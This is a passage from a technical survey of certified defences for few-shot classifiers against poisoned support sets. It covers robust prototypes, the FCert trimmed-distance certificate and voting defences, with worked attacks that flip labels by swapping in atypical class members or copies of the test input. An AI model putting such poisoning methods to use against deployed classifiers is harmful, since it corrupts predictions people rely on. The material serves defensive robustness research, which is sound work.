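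Coordinate-wise rules have larger errors on heavier-tailed data. When the only assumption is that the spread in every direction is at most σ, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) gives their error as σ√(εd), while the optimal error is σ√ε.

To put numbers on these growth rates, take ten clean samples with 512 independent Gaussian coordinates, each with standard deviation 1. One poisoned sample can move the coordinate-wise median by about 3.1 standard deviations along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, and the geometric median by about 2.4. Ordinary sampling error in that direction is only about a third of a standard deviation. If the defender instead projected the samples onto that direction and took a scalar median, one poisoned sample could move it by only 0.25 on average. Trimming the samples' distances to the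 test input is attractive because each distance is also a single number.

For clean but heavy-tailed data, Minsker compares the geometric and coordinate-wise medians as ways of combining averages from separate groups of samples. The geometric median has the better guarantee only with at least 165 dimensions at 90% confidence, or at least 15,806 at 99%.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the coordinate-wise rules in a setting with more data, where many machines train one model together. Each machine sends a gradient, a vector that indicates how to adjust the model, but some machines are Byzantine and may send anything. If a share α of the machines is Byzantine and each machine has n training examples, the attack adds an error proportional to Vα/√n for the median. Here V² is an upper bound on the total variance over all d coordinates, so V typically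 grows with √d. In the paper's lower bound for any method, this term has no factor of d, and the paper leaves open what the best dependence on d is.

The coordinate-wise rules still did well in their experiment. They divided the MNIST images of handwritten digits among 40 machines and reversed the labels on two of them, so that 0 became 9 and 1 became 8. This reduced the accuracy of a logistic regression model trained with the mean from 88.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. But each machine's vector is an average over 1,500 images, so the honest vectors lie closer together than support embeddings, which each come from a single image and number only a handful per class. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) also recommends the two rules mainly for low-dimensional problems, where they are simple,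 fast and accurate.

Some statistical methods avoid the √d factor. Spectral filtering looks for a direction in which the samples vary more than clean data should, removes the most extreme samples in that direction, and repeats. It works because outliers that together shift the mean in some direction also increase the variance in that direction.

With 5 to 15 support samples, a filter has almost no variance to analyse. Five samples in 512 dimensions vary in at most four directions. In data like the Gaussian example, the clean samples are nearly perpendicular to each other when measured from their centre, so each looks like an outlier in its own direction. A filter could still remove an extremely distant sample, but so could a simple check on its length. Diakonikolas and Kane's result for an estimator with error of order ε assumes a number of samples of order d/ε². Ignoring constants, that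 is 12,800 samples for 512 dimensions with one sample in five corrupted.

The Tukey median, which avoids the √d factor for Gaussian data, fails for a related reason. It is the deepest point in the data, where a point's depth is the smallest number of samples that any flat cut through the point leaves on one side. When there are more dimensions than samples, the samples normally form the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. Every point inside the simplex is equally deep, because some cut through the point separates a single corner from the rest. A poisoned sample is one of the corners, so the deepest point could be almost on top of it.

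### A certificate from intervals and boxes

Coordinate-wise prototypes allow a simple proof of robustness. The proof below combines the scalar bound with elementary geometry and does not come from a published paper.

1. In each coordinate j, sort the K values of a class. For T ≤ m, replacing T samples can move the trimmed mean only as far as its averaging window can slide, T places down or up the sorted list. This gives an interval from L_j to U_j.
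2. The poisoned prototype must lie in the box formed by these intervals, whatever the attacker does.
3. For a test embedding z, the largest possible squared distance to the true class's prototype is at most the sum over j of max(|z_j − L_j|, |z_j − U_j|)².
4. For a rival class, the smallest possible squared distance is at least the sum over j of the squared gap between z_j and the interval, with a gap of zero if z_j lies inside it.
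5. If the largest distance to the predicted class is smaller than the smallest distance to every rival, no attack with T replacements in each class can change the label.

For a total budget of T replacements, the defender checks every way of dividing T between the predicted class and one rival. The defender can do these calculations on a support set that may already be poisoned. If an attacker replaced T samples in the clean set, replacing those same T samples again can restore it. So if no set of T replacements changes the predicted label, the clean set would have given the same label.

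The three perpendicular samples show where the proof is loose. With T = 1, each coordinate's interval runs from 0 to 1, so the box is the whole unit cube. If embeddings can have any length, an attacker can move the prototype from the origin to (1, 1, 0) by replacing (0, 0, 1) with (1, 1, 0). However, no single replacement can move it to the corner (1, 1, 1). Each sample has a 1 in one coordinate, and replacing that sample leaves two 0s there, so the prototype's value in that coordinate stays at 0.

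The box therefore allows a shift of 1.73 when the largest possible one is 1.41. If the test input were at the origin and a rival prototype could come no closer to it than 1.5, the prediction would be safe but the box would not certify it. Replacing one of these three samples can move their geometric median by at most 0.82, so the geometric median is more stable here, but the box argument does not apply to it.

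With so few support samples, the defender can remove the looseness by checking every set of T samples that the attacker might replace. For each set, the attacker can choose every coordinate of the new samples freely, so the reachable prototypes exactly fill a smaller box. In the example, the three small boxes are the three faces of the cube that meet at the origin. Two replacements in five samples give 10 sets to check, and four in ten give 210. The result is exact if embeddings can take any value, and valid but conservative if they must have unit length.

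Neither version overcomes the dimension problem. In the Gaussian example with ten samples and 512 coordinates, and one replacement allowed in each class, the single box can certify a typical test input only if the class centres are about 23 standard deviations apart. That is roughly the distance from a test input to the centre of its own class. Checking each possible replacement separately reduces the required separation to about 17 standard deviations.

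### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers tried robust prototypes on mislabelled examples before anyone certified them against attackers. *RNNP* (Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri, 2020) keeps the mean but tries to correct it. It creates extra points by mixing 80% of each support embedding with 20% of another from the same class. It then runs three rounds of soft k-means clustering on the support embeddings, the mixtures and the test input, starting from the ordinary class means. Each point has some weight in every cluster, and more in nearer ones. A mislabelled dog is likely to lie close to the correctly labelled dogs, so the clustering can move much of its weight back to the right class.

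On 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet with 40% of the labels wrong, the method raised a prototype classifier's accuracy from 64.6% to 69.0%. With 20% wrong, it raised accuracy by only about one point. Mazumder and colleagues report the best of five runs for every method.

Liang and colleagues later tested the same method with a much smaller encoder and found almost no gain at 40%, where it scored 51.6% against 51.4% for the plain mean. The smaller encoder probably separates the classes less cleanly, which makes the clustering less effective.

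Their own comparison covers the geometric median and several rules that give less weight to samples unlike the rest of their class. All the rules use the same frozen four-layer encoder, and each accuracy is an average over 10,000 tasks. Symmetric noise replaces samples with random ones from the other classes in the task. With paired noise, a class's wrong samples all come from one other class, and with outlier noise they come from classes outside the task. The table gives accuracy on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, where 40% noise means two wrong samples in each class.

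| Prototype | No noise | 20% symmetric | 40% symmetric | 40% paired | 40% outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 68.3% | 62.4% | 51.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% |
| Geometric median | 68.5% | 63.2% | 51.9% | 48.8% | 57.9% |
| Weighted by cosine similarity | 68.2% | 63.5% | 52.4% | 49.4% | 58.4% |
| Learned (TraNFS-3) | 68.5% | 65.1% | 56.7% | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| Mean of the correct samples only | 68.2% | 66.1% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |

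The last row shows the ideal accuracy, which requires knowing which labels are wrong. The geometric median doesn't lower accuracy on clean data, but it closes only about a fifth of the gap between the mean and the ideal at 20% noise, and 4% of it at 40% symmetric noise. With three samples per class, one of them mislabelled, it again closes about a fifth of the gap, raising accuracy from 48.8% to 50.4% where the ideal is 56.9%.

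The gains may be so small because of how Weiszfeld's algorithm weights samples. It reduces a sample's influence only if that sample lies further from the prototype than the others do. In a high-dimensional space, a mislabelled image may be only slightly further away than a correct one, so all the weights are nearly equal and the geometric median stays close to the mean.

TraNFS, the learned rule, uses a transformer that Liang and colleagues trained on support sets with deliberately wrong labels. It does clearly better on label swaps, but it guarantees no limit on a poisoned sample's effect, and an attacker could optimise against it.

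*CRoF* (Deng, Han and colleagues, 2024), a more recent paper on CLIP, compares each labelled image with text descriptions of the classes and spreads its label over several plausible classes when the two disagree. On the object data set Caltech101, with ten images per class and 60% of the labels wrong, this method raised the accuracy of one CLIP-based classifier, Tip-Adapter-F, from 73.6% to 85.6%. Another, CLIP-Adapter, gained only 1.5 points, from 88.3% to 89.8%. These gains do not show how a median would perform on CLIP embeddings, because the method corrects labels and does not change the prototype rule.

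Random label noise is an easier test than poisoning. A mislabelled photograph still has an embedding somewhere among those of its true class, whereas an attacker can choose an embedding for its effect on a particular test input and adapt it to the defender's rule. Random errors also partly cancel out because they pull the prototypes in different directions. When Liang and colleagues made the errors consistent by pairing the classes, the mean lost another 3.6 points with the same number of wrong samples, and paired noise still doesn't target a particular test input.

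The averages also don't show the worst cases. An accuracy of 63% at 20% noise describes typical tasks with random errors, whereas an attacker picks the errors that do the most damage. Random mislabelling at that rate lowered the accuracy of mean prototypes by only about six points. The joint attack by Oldewage and colleagues, on the same share of the support set, lowered accuracy by about 46 points on CIFAR-100. The classifiers and images differed, so the comparison is rough.

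Label-noise experiments can still rule out a defence. An attacker who can replace samples at will can use real images from another class, so a rule that does badly on paired noise will do at least as badly against a capable attacker with the same budget.

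## Trimming the distances to the test input, and the certificate this gives

With coordinate-wise prototypes, small shifts in hundreds of coordinates add up to a large shift. FCert, which Wang and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, avoids this by reducing each support sample to a single number, its distance from the test input, and taking a trimmed mean of those numbers. The scalar results on breakdown and bias therefore apply to the classifier directly.

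### How FCert labels a test input

For every class, FCert goes through three steps.

1. It computes the distance between the test input's embedding and each of the class's K support embeddings. The default is the squared straight-line distance.
2. It sorts the K distances from smallest to largest, d₁ to d_K.
3. It discards the m smallest and the m largest and averages the rest, which gives the class's score:

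$$R = \frac{1}{K-2m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{K-m} d_i.$$

The test input gets the label of the class with the lowest score.

The design relies on a good encoder placing an input nearer to most examples of its own class than to most examples of other classes. It also relies on each distance involving only one support sample. If an attacker replaces T of a class's K support samples, the other K − T distances don't change, so most of the distances are still genuine as long as T is less than half of K.

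FCert trims the distances separately for each test input instead of forming a prototype vector. A sample on the eastern edge of a class is the nearest sample to a test input further east and the farthest from one to the west, so FCert discards it in both cases. For a test input to the north, the same sample may fall in the middle of the list, and FCert keeps it. A poisoned sample can therefore do more harm to some test inputs than to others, so each prediction needs its own certificate. The user also has to store every support embedding, which in a 5-way 5-shot task means 25 vectors instead of 5 prototypes. This adds very little overhead compared with running the encoder.

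Discarding the largest distances protects the true class from samples placed far from the test input, and discarding the smallest removes the feature collisions of Shafahi and colleagues from the other classes. Because the true class is not known in advance, FCert trims both ends in every class. This also discards the true class's closest samples.

### The median and the average distance

By default, Wang and colleagues set m to (K − 1)/2, rounded down. This is the largest possible trim count, so the default score is the median distance.

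When K is odd, the label then depends only on the ranking of the distances, which squaring does not change. Plain and squared distances therefore give the same labels and certificates. For unit-length embeddings, cosine distance does too, because it is half the squared distance. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues found that the choice of distance made little difference in 5-shot tasks.

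At the other extreme, m = 0, the score is the plain average of the squared distances. One might expect this to be the prototype rule again, but it isn't quite. Let z be the test embedding, h₁ to h_K the support embeddings and p their mean. Writing each z − h_i as (z − p) + (p − h_i) and squaring gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert z-h_i\rVert^2 = \lVert z-p\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert h_i-p\rVert^2.$$

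The cross terms vanish because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The last term is the class's scatter, which measures how spread out its samples are. Scatter raises the average distance, which makes the class less likely to be chosen, but it has no effect on the prototype rule.

The two rules can disagree even on clean data. Suppose class A has samples at −3 and 3 on a line, class B has two samples at 4, and the test input is at 1. The class means are 0 and 4, so the squared distances to them are 1 and 9, and the prototype rule chooses A. The average squared distances to the samples are 10 for A and 9 for B, so the average-distance rule chooses B. For unit-length embeddings, the scatter equals 1 − ‖p‖² and the average squared distance reduces to 2 − 2z·p. The class with the smallest average is then the one with the largest dot product z·p, which is how Lai and colleagues write the prototype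 rule.

Scatter also changes which attacks work. In the example from the first section, class A has five samples at (1, 0), class B has five at (0, 1), and the test input at (0.8, 0.6) belongs to A. The table shows the scores of A and B under three rules when the attacker replaces one sample. Each rule predicts the class with the lower score.

| Replaced sample | Mean prototype (A / B) | Average distance (A / B) | Median distance (A / B) |
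|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 / 0.80 | 0.40 / 0.80 | 0.40 / 0.80 |
| One in A, opposite the test input | 0.54 / 0.80 | 1.12 / 0.80 | 0.40 / 0.80 |
| One in B, a copy of the test input | 0.40 / 0.51 | 0.40 / 0.64 | 0.40 / 0.80 |
| One in B, at (0.97, −0.24) | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.79 | 0.40 / 0.80 |

The average distance is more fragile than the mean prototype when a sample lies far from the test input, because the sample's full squared distance of 4 enters the average, and that single replacement flips the label. The average distance is more robust when the sample lies near the test input. No distance can fall below zero, so an attacker can do no better than copy the test input, and overshooting it gains almost nothing.

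The median doesn't move in any of these cases. It wouldn't move with two replacements in each class either, though this is largely because the ten samples lie at only two points.

### How far an attacker can move a class's score

For more realistic classes, the score does move. Let U(T) be the highest score and L(T) the lowest that an attacker can give a class by replacing T of its samples, where T is at most m. They are

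$$U(T)=\frac{1}{K-2m}\sum_{i=m+1+T}^{K-m+T} d_i, \qquad L(T)=\frac{1}{K-2m}\sum_{i=m+1-T}^{K-m-T} d_i.$$

This is the sliding window from the scalar analysis, moved T places up or down the sorted list of clean distances.

Wang and colleagues prove the formula for U(T) with an exchange argument, which turns any supposedly optimal attack into a standard one without weakening it. For a class with distances 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, where m = 2 and T = 1, the score is the median, 0.30.

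They first show that an attacker who can change T distances does at least as well by changing the T smallest as by changing any others. Suppose the attacker raises the 0.45 to 0.90. The sorted list becomes 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.60, 0.90, and the median is still 0.30. If the attacker raises the 0.20 to 0.90 instead, the list contains 0.45 in place of 0.20. Each position in the sorted list is then at least as large as under the first attack, so the score cannot be lower. Here it rises to 0.45. The same exchange works whenever the attacker changes a larger distance and spares a smaller one, and repeating it leads to an attack on the T smallest distances.

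Wang and colleagues show that the attacker can never do better than setting the new values to d_K, the largest clean distance. Raising a smaller new value to d_K cannot lower the score. A new value above d_K is among the T largest distances in the list, and because T is at most m, trimming discards it, so its exact size makes no difference. In the example, 0.60 does as much damage as 0.90 or 9,000. The same argument in reverse gives L(T), where the attacker turns the T largest distances into copies of the smallest.

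The counting argument from the scalar analysis gives the same bound, and Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026) use a version of it for the median in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*. They also explain that standard robustness results are a poor basis for this kind of proof because they usually bound how far an estimate lies from the true centre of the population, whereas a certificate needs a bound on how far the estimate moves from its clean value. If one of n Gaussian values is replaced, a guarantee about the true centre only shows that the median shifts by at most order 1/√n, while the actual shift is of order 1/n.

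The window formula had also appeared in privacy research. To hide any one person's record, a statistician can add random noise to a result, and the amount depends on how far replacing a record could move that result. Bun and Steinke (2019), in *Average-Case Averages*, calculated this distance for the trimmed mean. Their expression agrees with U(1) and L(1) for one replacement, and it becomes infinite once m values are already corrupt.

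### The condition under each budget

FCert certifies a prediction by comparing the highest score that the predicted class could have with the lowest score that a rival could have. Call the predicted class y and the rival c. With a per-class budget of T, the label cannot change if

$$U_y(T) < L_c(T) \quad \text{for every rival } c.$$

With a total budget, it is again enough to check every split of the T replacements between the predicted class and one rival:

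$$U_y(t) < L_c(T-t) \quad \text{for every rival } c \text{ and every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T.$$

An attacker who swaps the labels of two images uses two replacements from the total budget, one in each class.

The certified poisoning size is the largest T, up to m, that meets the condition, or zero if even T = 1 fails. As T grows, U grows and L shrinks, so once the condition fails, it fails for every larger T. Wang, Zou and Jia therefore find the certified size with a binary search, which repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining range. With 15 samples per class, m is 7 and three tests are enough, though trying every value would hardly take longer. Even under the total budget, a test of T = 7 with 15 classes compares at most 112 pairs of numbers. Their published code has a separate mode for each budget.

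If a prediction has a certified size of S under the per-class budget, its certified size under the total budget is at least S and at most 2S + 1. The upper limit holds because the per-class condition fails at S + 1, and an attacker with 2S + 2 replacements in total can put S + 1 in each of the two classes that matter.

The paper's theorem assumes a clean support set, which a user may not have. Like the box certificate, the test is also valid on a support set that may already be poisoned.

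### A worked certificate

Suppose that a test input has the following sorted distances to five support samples of the predicted class and five of its closest rival:

- Predicted class: 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60
- Rival: 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.95

With the default m = 2, the scores are the medians, 0.30 and 0.80. Each replacement can move a median by one place.

| Samples replaced in the class | Highest score of the predicted class | Lowest score of the rival |
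|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Under the per-class budget, the prediction is safe at T = 1, because 0.45 is less than 0.70, but not at T = 2, because 0.60 is greater than 0.50. The certified size is therefore 1.

Under the total budget with T = 2, the attacker can put both replacements in the predicted class (0.60 against 0.80), one in each class (0.45 against 0.70), or both in the rival class (0.30 against 0.50). The predicted class has the smaller distance in all three cases, so the certified size is 2.

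With m = 1, the score is the average of the middle three distances, which is 0.33 for the predicted class and 0.78 for the rival. At worst, one replacement in each class changes these to 0.45 and 0.67. The predicted class still has the smaller score, so the certified size is 1 under both budgets. It cannot be higher, because trimming one value from each end protects against only one replacement.

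For an odd number of samples and the default m, the per-class certificate can be stated geometrically. T replacements in each class are harmless exactly when some sphere around the test input contains at least (K + 1)/2 + T samples of the predicted class and leaves at least as many of each rival's samples outside. After the replacements, a majority of the predicted class's samples are still inside the sphere and a majority of each rival's are still outside. In the example, T = 1 meets this condition because a sphere of squared radius 0.6 has four samples of the predicted class strictly inside and four of the rival's outside. T = 2 would require all five inside and all five outside, which is impossible because the rival has a sample at squared distance 0.50, closer than the predicted class's sample at 0.60.

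*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) uses a similar counting argument for models that predict a number. It certifies that a median stays below a fixed threshold, and the certificate depends only on how many values lie on each side of it. FCert has no fixed threshold because an attacker can also change the rival class's score.

### Margin, bias and breakdown

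Subtracting the clean scores from both sides of the per-class condition gives an equivalent one:

$$\bigl[U_y(T)-R_y\bigr] + \bigl[R_c-L_c(T)\bigr] < R_c-R_y.$$

The first bracket is the worst-case upward bias of the predicted class, and the second is the worst-case downward bias of the rival. The right-hand side is the margin, the gap between the two scores before the attack. A prediction is certified as long as the sum of the two biases is below the margin. In the example with m = 2, the margin is 0.50. One replacement per class gives biases of 0.15 and 0.10, which sum to 0.25, so the prediction is certified. Two replacements per class give biases of 0.30 each, and their sum of 0.60 exceeds the margin.

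The breakdown point affects the certificate only by capping T at m. Either this cap or the margin can limit the certificate. With m = 2, the per-class certificate stopped at 1 because the margin was too small to certify 2. The total-budget certificate stopped at 2 because of the cap, since an attacker who puts three replacements in one class controls that class's median. With m = 1, the cap limited both certificates.

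A larger m raises the ceiling but doesn't guarantee a better certificate. Suppose the predicted class has distances 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.75, and the rival has 0.60, 0.65, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. With m = 2, one replacement in each class can move the medians to 0.70 and 0.65, so the per-class certificate is zero. With m = 1, the same attack moves the trimmed means only to 0.58 and 0.68, and the certificate is 1. The predicted class's median jumps the whole gap from 0.30 to 0.70, while the trimmed mean spreads that jump over three values. Such cases seem to be a minority in practice, because Wang and colleagues report higher certified accuracy with larger m. Picking the better m separately for each test input would void the guarantee, since poisoned samples could influence the choice.

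With odd K and the default m, the certificate reaches the ceiling under the per-class budget only if every sample of the predicted class is closer to the test input than every sample of every rival. This condition is demanding, and whether it holds depends almost entirely on the encoder. A stronger encoder widens the margin and draws the samples of a class together, which reduces the bias.

Working with distances also helps in high dimensions. In the earlier Gaussian example, with ten samples per class, 512 coordinates of standard deviation 1 and one replacement allowed in each class, the box certificate needed class centres about 23 standard deviations apart, or 17 in its refined form. FCert with the default m needs only about 5. The squared distances from a typical test input to the samples of its own class are around 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 55. One replacement can raise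 the median squared distance by about a quarter of that standard deviation, or 14, and a replacement in the rival class can lower its median by about the same amount. The distance between the centres therefore has to add 28 to the squared distance, which requires a separation of √28, or about 5.3.

Iverson and colleagues prove a result that suggests no prototype vector could fully escape the effect of high dimension. Consider any estimator of a Gaussian mean whose error on clean data is of the best possible order. In large samples of n values, an attacker who replaces a share η of them can move the estimate by at least the order of

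$$\eta + \sqrt{\eta d/n},$$

where d is the number of dimensions. The second term appears even if someone merely swaps the chosen samples for fresh clean ones. A certificate that works by limiting how far an accurate prototype can move must therefore allow for a shift that grows with the dimension. FCert estimates no vector, so the result does not apply to it.

### Whether real images can reach the bounds

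Wang and colleagues also prove that their certificate is tight. For every prediction with certified size T*, there is an attack with T* + 1 replacements that changes the label or at least produces a tie. If an attacker can choose the distances freely, this follows almost directly from the bounds. U and L are the exact extremes that T replacements can produce, and the two classes share no samples, so an attacker can reach both extremes at once. The single box certificate is not tight, because an attacker cannot reach some of the box's corners. The tightness result applies only to FCert, and another classifier might tolerate more poison on the same data.

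Attackers have to supply images, though, and the encoder determines the distances. This restriction does not matter up to T = m, because the paper's construction uses images already in the support set. In the predicted class, the attacker replaces T samples, for example the T nearest to the test input, with copies of that class's farthest sample. In the rival class, the attacker replaces T samples, for example the T farthest, with copies of that class's nearest sample.

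In the worked example with m = 2, the attacker can overwrite the samples at 0.20 and 0.25 with copies of the one at 0.60. The distances become 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60. In the rival class, they overwrite the samples at 0.85 and 0.95 with copies of the one at 0.50, which gives 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80. The medians are now 0.60 and 0.50, so the label flips.

Every image in this attack is genuine and correctly labelled. The attacker needs to know the distances but does not need to alter any of the images. A user could defeat exact copies by removing duplicates, but this would probably not stop lightly cropped or recompressed copies, which would have nearly the same embeddings, or other photographs at similar distances. The worst case below the ceiling is therefore a practical attack that uses the least typical members of each class.

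Above the ceiling, Wang and colleagues note only that the upper bound can become arbitrarily large. This cannot happen with a real encoder whose embeddings have unit length. With odd K and the default m, however, an attacker can still defeat the defence using real images. If the attacker replaces m + 1 of a rival class's examples with copies of the test image, the copies form a majority and the class's median distance is zero. The test input then gets that class's label unless the true class also scores zero. The threat model permits these wrongly labelled copies. If someone checks the labels by eye, the attacker can use feature collisions instead.

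With lighter trimming, the answer depends on how far an image can be from the test input. In the worked example with m = 1 and a total budget of 2, the attacker can succeed only by using both replacements on the predicted class. Trimming then discards one of the two poisoned distances, and the other is averaged with 0.45 and 0.60. To raise that average to the rival's 0.78, the remaining poisoned distance must be at least 1.30. For unit-length embeddings, this requires an image with a cosine similarity of 0.35 or less to the test input. If no such image exists, the prediction is safe at T = 2, although FCert certifies it only at T = 1. Bun and Steinke handle bounded values by padding the sorted list with the smallest and largest possible values, and the same method would extend this certificate.

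In one experiment, Wang and colleagues attacked FCert on photographs of birds, with 15 classes, 15 samples per class and m = 5, less than the default of 7. Accuracy was 98% without an attack and 94% with four poisoned samples in every class. It fell to 54% with six, one more than the ceiling, and to zero with eight. With six, one poisoned distance per class survives trimming and is averaged with four clean ones. The attack did not move that distance far enough to flip every prediction, although a stronger attack might. With eight, three of the five remaining distances are poisoned.

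## Measured robustness compared with voting defences

Before FCert, the leading certified defences against poisoned training data let many classifiers, or many training samples, vote on the label, so that a few poisoned samples could control only a few votes. Researchers designed these methods for training sets with thousands of examples, but the defences also work on a support set of 25 or 50, so they are the natural standard for judging trimmed distances.

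### Three kinds of vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into disjoint subsets, trains one classifier on each and returns the most common label. A poisoned sample sits in a single subset, so it can change only one vote. Each changed vote can move from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If ten classifiers split 9 to 1, three changed votes leave the leader ahead by 6 to 4, and a fourth produces a tie.

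Partition voting needs a rule that assigns samples to subsets. Levine and Feizi use a hash function, which computes a number from the sample's content. If an attacker replaces an image, the old version disappears from one subset and the new one may be assigned to another, so Levine and Feizi count a replacement as two changes. Lai and colleagues count it as one, which is correct if a sample's subset depends on its place in the support set rather than its content.

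This method's weakness on large training sets is that each voter trains on little data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Levine and Feizi could certify half of the test images against only nine insertions or deletions, which amounts to four replacements. A frozen encoder removes much of this problem because a classifier built on it can be fairly accurate with just one labelled example per class.

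A k-nearest-neighbour classifier already works by voting, since the k training samples closest to the test input vote with their labels. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, showed that this voting is enough to certify a prediction against a limited number of poisoned samples. An attacker can move away a neighbour that has the leading label, so that a sample with a rival label takes its place, or insert a sample with a rival label that pushes such a neighbour out. Either change narrows the gap between the two labels by at most two votes.

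The third method is bagging, in which each voter learns from a random subsample. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a guarantee that holds for any type of voter. Suppose the training set has n samples and each voter gets s of them, drawn at random with replacement. If T samples are poisoned, a voter avoids all of them with probability (1 − T/n)^s. All the other voters might switch from the leader to the runner-up. The label is therefore safe, apart from a small rounding term, as long as

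$$2\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{T}{n}\right)^{s}\right] < p_1-p_2,$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the two leading labels on clean data. Nobody can train a voter on every possible subsample, so the user estimates the shares from perhaps 1,000 voters. The guarantee then holds only with a chosen level of confidence, whereas the other certificates are exact.

### How many poisons each vote can tolerate

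Wang and colleagues set up partition voting and bagging so that each voter is a prototype classifier built from about one sample per class. Partition voting uses K subsets, and bagging uses 1,000 subsamples of C samples each. The third rival method, the neighbour vote, uses the K nearest samples.

These settings limit what each method could certify even with an ideal encoder, one that places every sample of the true class closer to the test input than any other sample. The table gives the largest possible certified size under the total budget, assuming that ties count as failures, every subset in partition voting has exactly one sample per class, and a replacement affects one subset.

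| Task | Partition voting | Neighbour vote | Bagging | FCert (default m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-way 5-shot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10-way 10-shot | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 15-way 15-shot | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Bagging does worst because its subsamples are random. In a 5-way 5-shot task, a third of the subsamples contain no sample of the true class, so the voters trained on them cannot choose it. The true class therefore gets at most 67% of the votes and the runner-up at least 8%, a gap of at most 59 points. One replacement affects 18% of the voters and can narrow the gap by 37 points, but two can narrow it by 68, enough to close it. If each replacement counts as two changes, as in Levine and Feizi's version, the figures for partition voting fall to 1, 2 and 3.

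The voting defences do far worse under the per-class budget. Wang and colleagues used as many classes as shots in their main image experiments, so an attacker with T = 1 has K replacements in total, enough for one in every subset. In each rival class, the attacker replaces one sample with a copy of the test input, choosing a different subset each time. In the remaining subset, the attacker moves the true class's sample far away. Every voter then picks a wrong class.

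The neighbour vote fails in nearly the same way. In a 15-way 15-shot task, 14 copies of the test input, one from each rival class, fill all but one of the 15 places, producing a 15-way tie. Bagging also certifies nothing at T = 1, because 5, 10 or 15 replacements exceed the limits in the table. FCert's ceiling remains 2, 4 and 7. It scores each class separately, so poison in a third class does not affect the comparison between the true class and its closest rival. In a vote, all classes share one pool of votes, so poison in any class can take votes from the true class.

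### Votes and median distances on the same samples

Under the total budget, partition voting, the neighbour vote and FCert have equal ceilings, so the difference lies in how often they reach them. The worked certificate in the previous section had these distances:

- Predicted class: 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60
- Rival: 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.95

FCert certifies this prediction for two replacements in total. The five nearest neighbours are four samples of the predicted class and the rival's sample at 0.50, so the neighbour vote is 4 to 1, which certifies only one replacement. The vote does not count the predicted class's fifth sample, which lies just beyond the cut-off, or the rival's other four, which are further away.

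In a two-class task with odd K and k = K, FCert with the default m certifies everything that the neighbour vote certifies. A neighbour vote is safe against T replacements if the leading class is ahead by at least 2T + 1 votes. The sphere around the test input that holds the K nearest samples must then contain at least (K + 1)/2 + T samples of the predicted class, and at least that many samples of the rival class must lie outside it. FCert's certificate under the stricter per-class budget has the same condition, but a sphere of any radius can meet it, not only the one that holds K samples. With more than two classes, FCert may not certify everything that the neighbour vote does, because the remaining votes may be split among several rivals.

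The robustness that partition voting certifies depends on how the samples are split into subsets. With one sample per class in each subset, a voter compares one distance from the predicted class with one from the rival. In the example, the rival wins a vote only if its sample at 0.50 is in the same subset as the predicted class's sample at 0.60, and the chance of that is one in five. The vote is then 4 to 1, which certifies robustness to one replacement. Otherwise it is 5 to 0, which certifies robustness to two.

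The vote can also certify more replacements than FCert when the random split is favourable. Suppose the predicted class has distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, and the rival has 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0. FCert certifies only one replacement in total, because replacing one sample in each class could move the medians to 0.7 and 0.5 and change the prediction. But the vote is 5 to 0 and survives two replacements if the samples at 0.7 and 0.8 share subsets with two of the rival's three farthest samples. This happens in 30% of random splits.

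With an odd K and the default m, FCert's label depends only on the ranking of the distances, so the common description that votes discard how close each sample is while distances keep it is only partly true here. FCert's advantage is that it ranks all the samples of two classes against each other. Partition voting uses 5 of the 25 possible comparisons between two classes of five, and the neighbour vote uses only which samples fall inside the cut-off.

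### FCert's own experiments

Wang and colleagues tested FCert on three image collections: CUB200-2011 (photographs of 200 bird species), CIFAR-FS (small images of everyday objects and animals) and tieredImageNet (a large subset of ImageNet). They drew all samples from the test portion of each collection and embedded them with CLIP or DINOv2. The tasks were 5-way 5-shot, 10-way 10-shot and 15-way 15-shot. For each setting, they drew 20 random support sets and classified one new image per class in each, for a total of 100, 200 or 300 test inputs.

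They report that FCert had the highest certified accuracy of the four certified methods in every setting and under both budgets. Without poison, it was about as accurate as mean prototypes and as linear probing, which trains a linear classifier on the embeddings. The arithmetic above shows that the voting methods are already at a severe disadvantage under the per-class budget. The result under the total budget is more informative because the ceilings do not favour FCert over partition voting or the neighbour vote, unless each replacement counts as two changes, which would halve what partition voting can certify.

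The text experiments used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of 18,000 forum posts on 20 topics, with embeddings from Google's PaLM-2 and from OpenAI. FCert again performed best. Its certificate applies to text unchanged because it uses only distances. These commercial services do not reveal the gradients that an attacker would use to push a sample away from the test input, so Wang and colleagues attacked the undefended methods by replacing samples of the true class with posts from another class. This attack is probably weaker, so the measured accuracy of the undefended methods on text may overstate their robustness.

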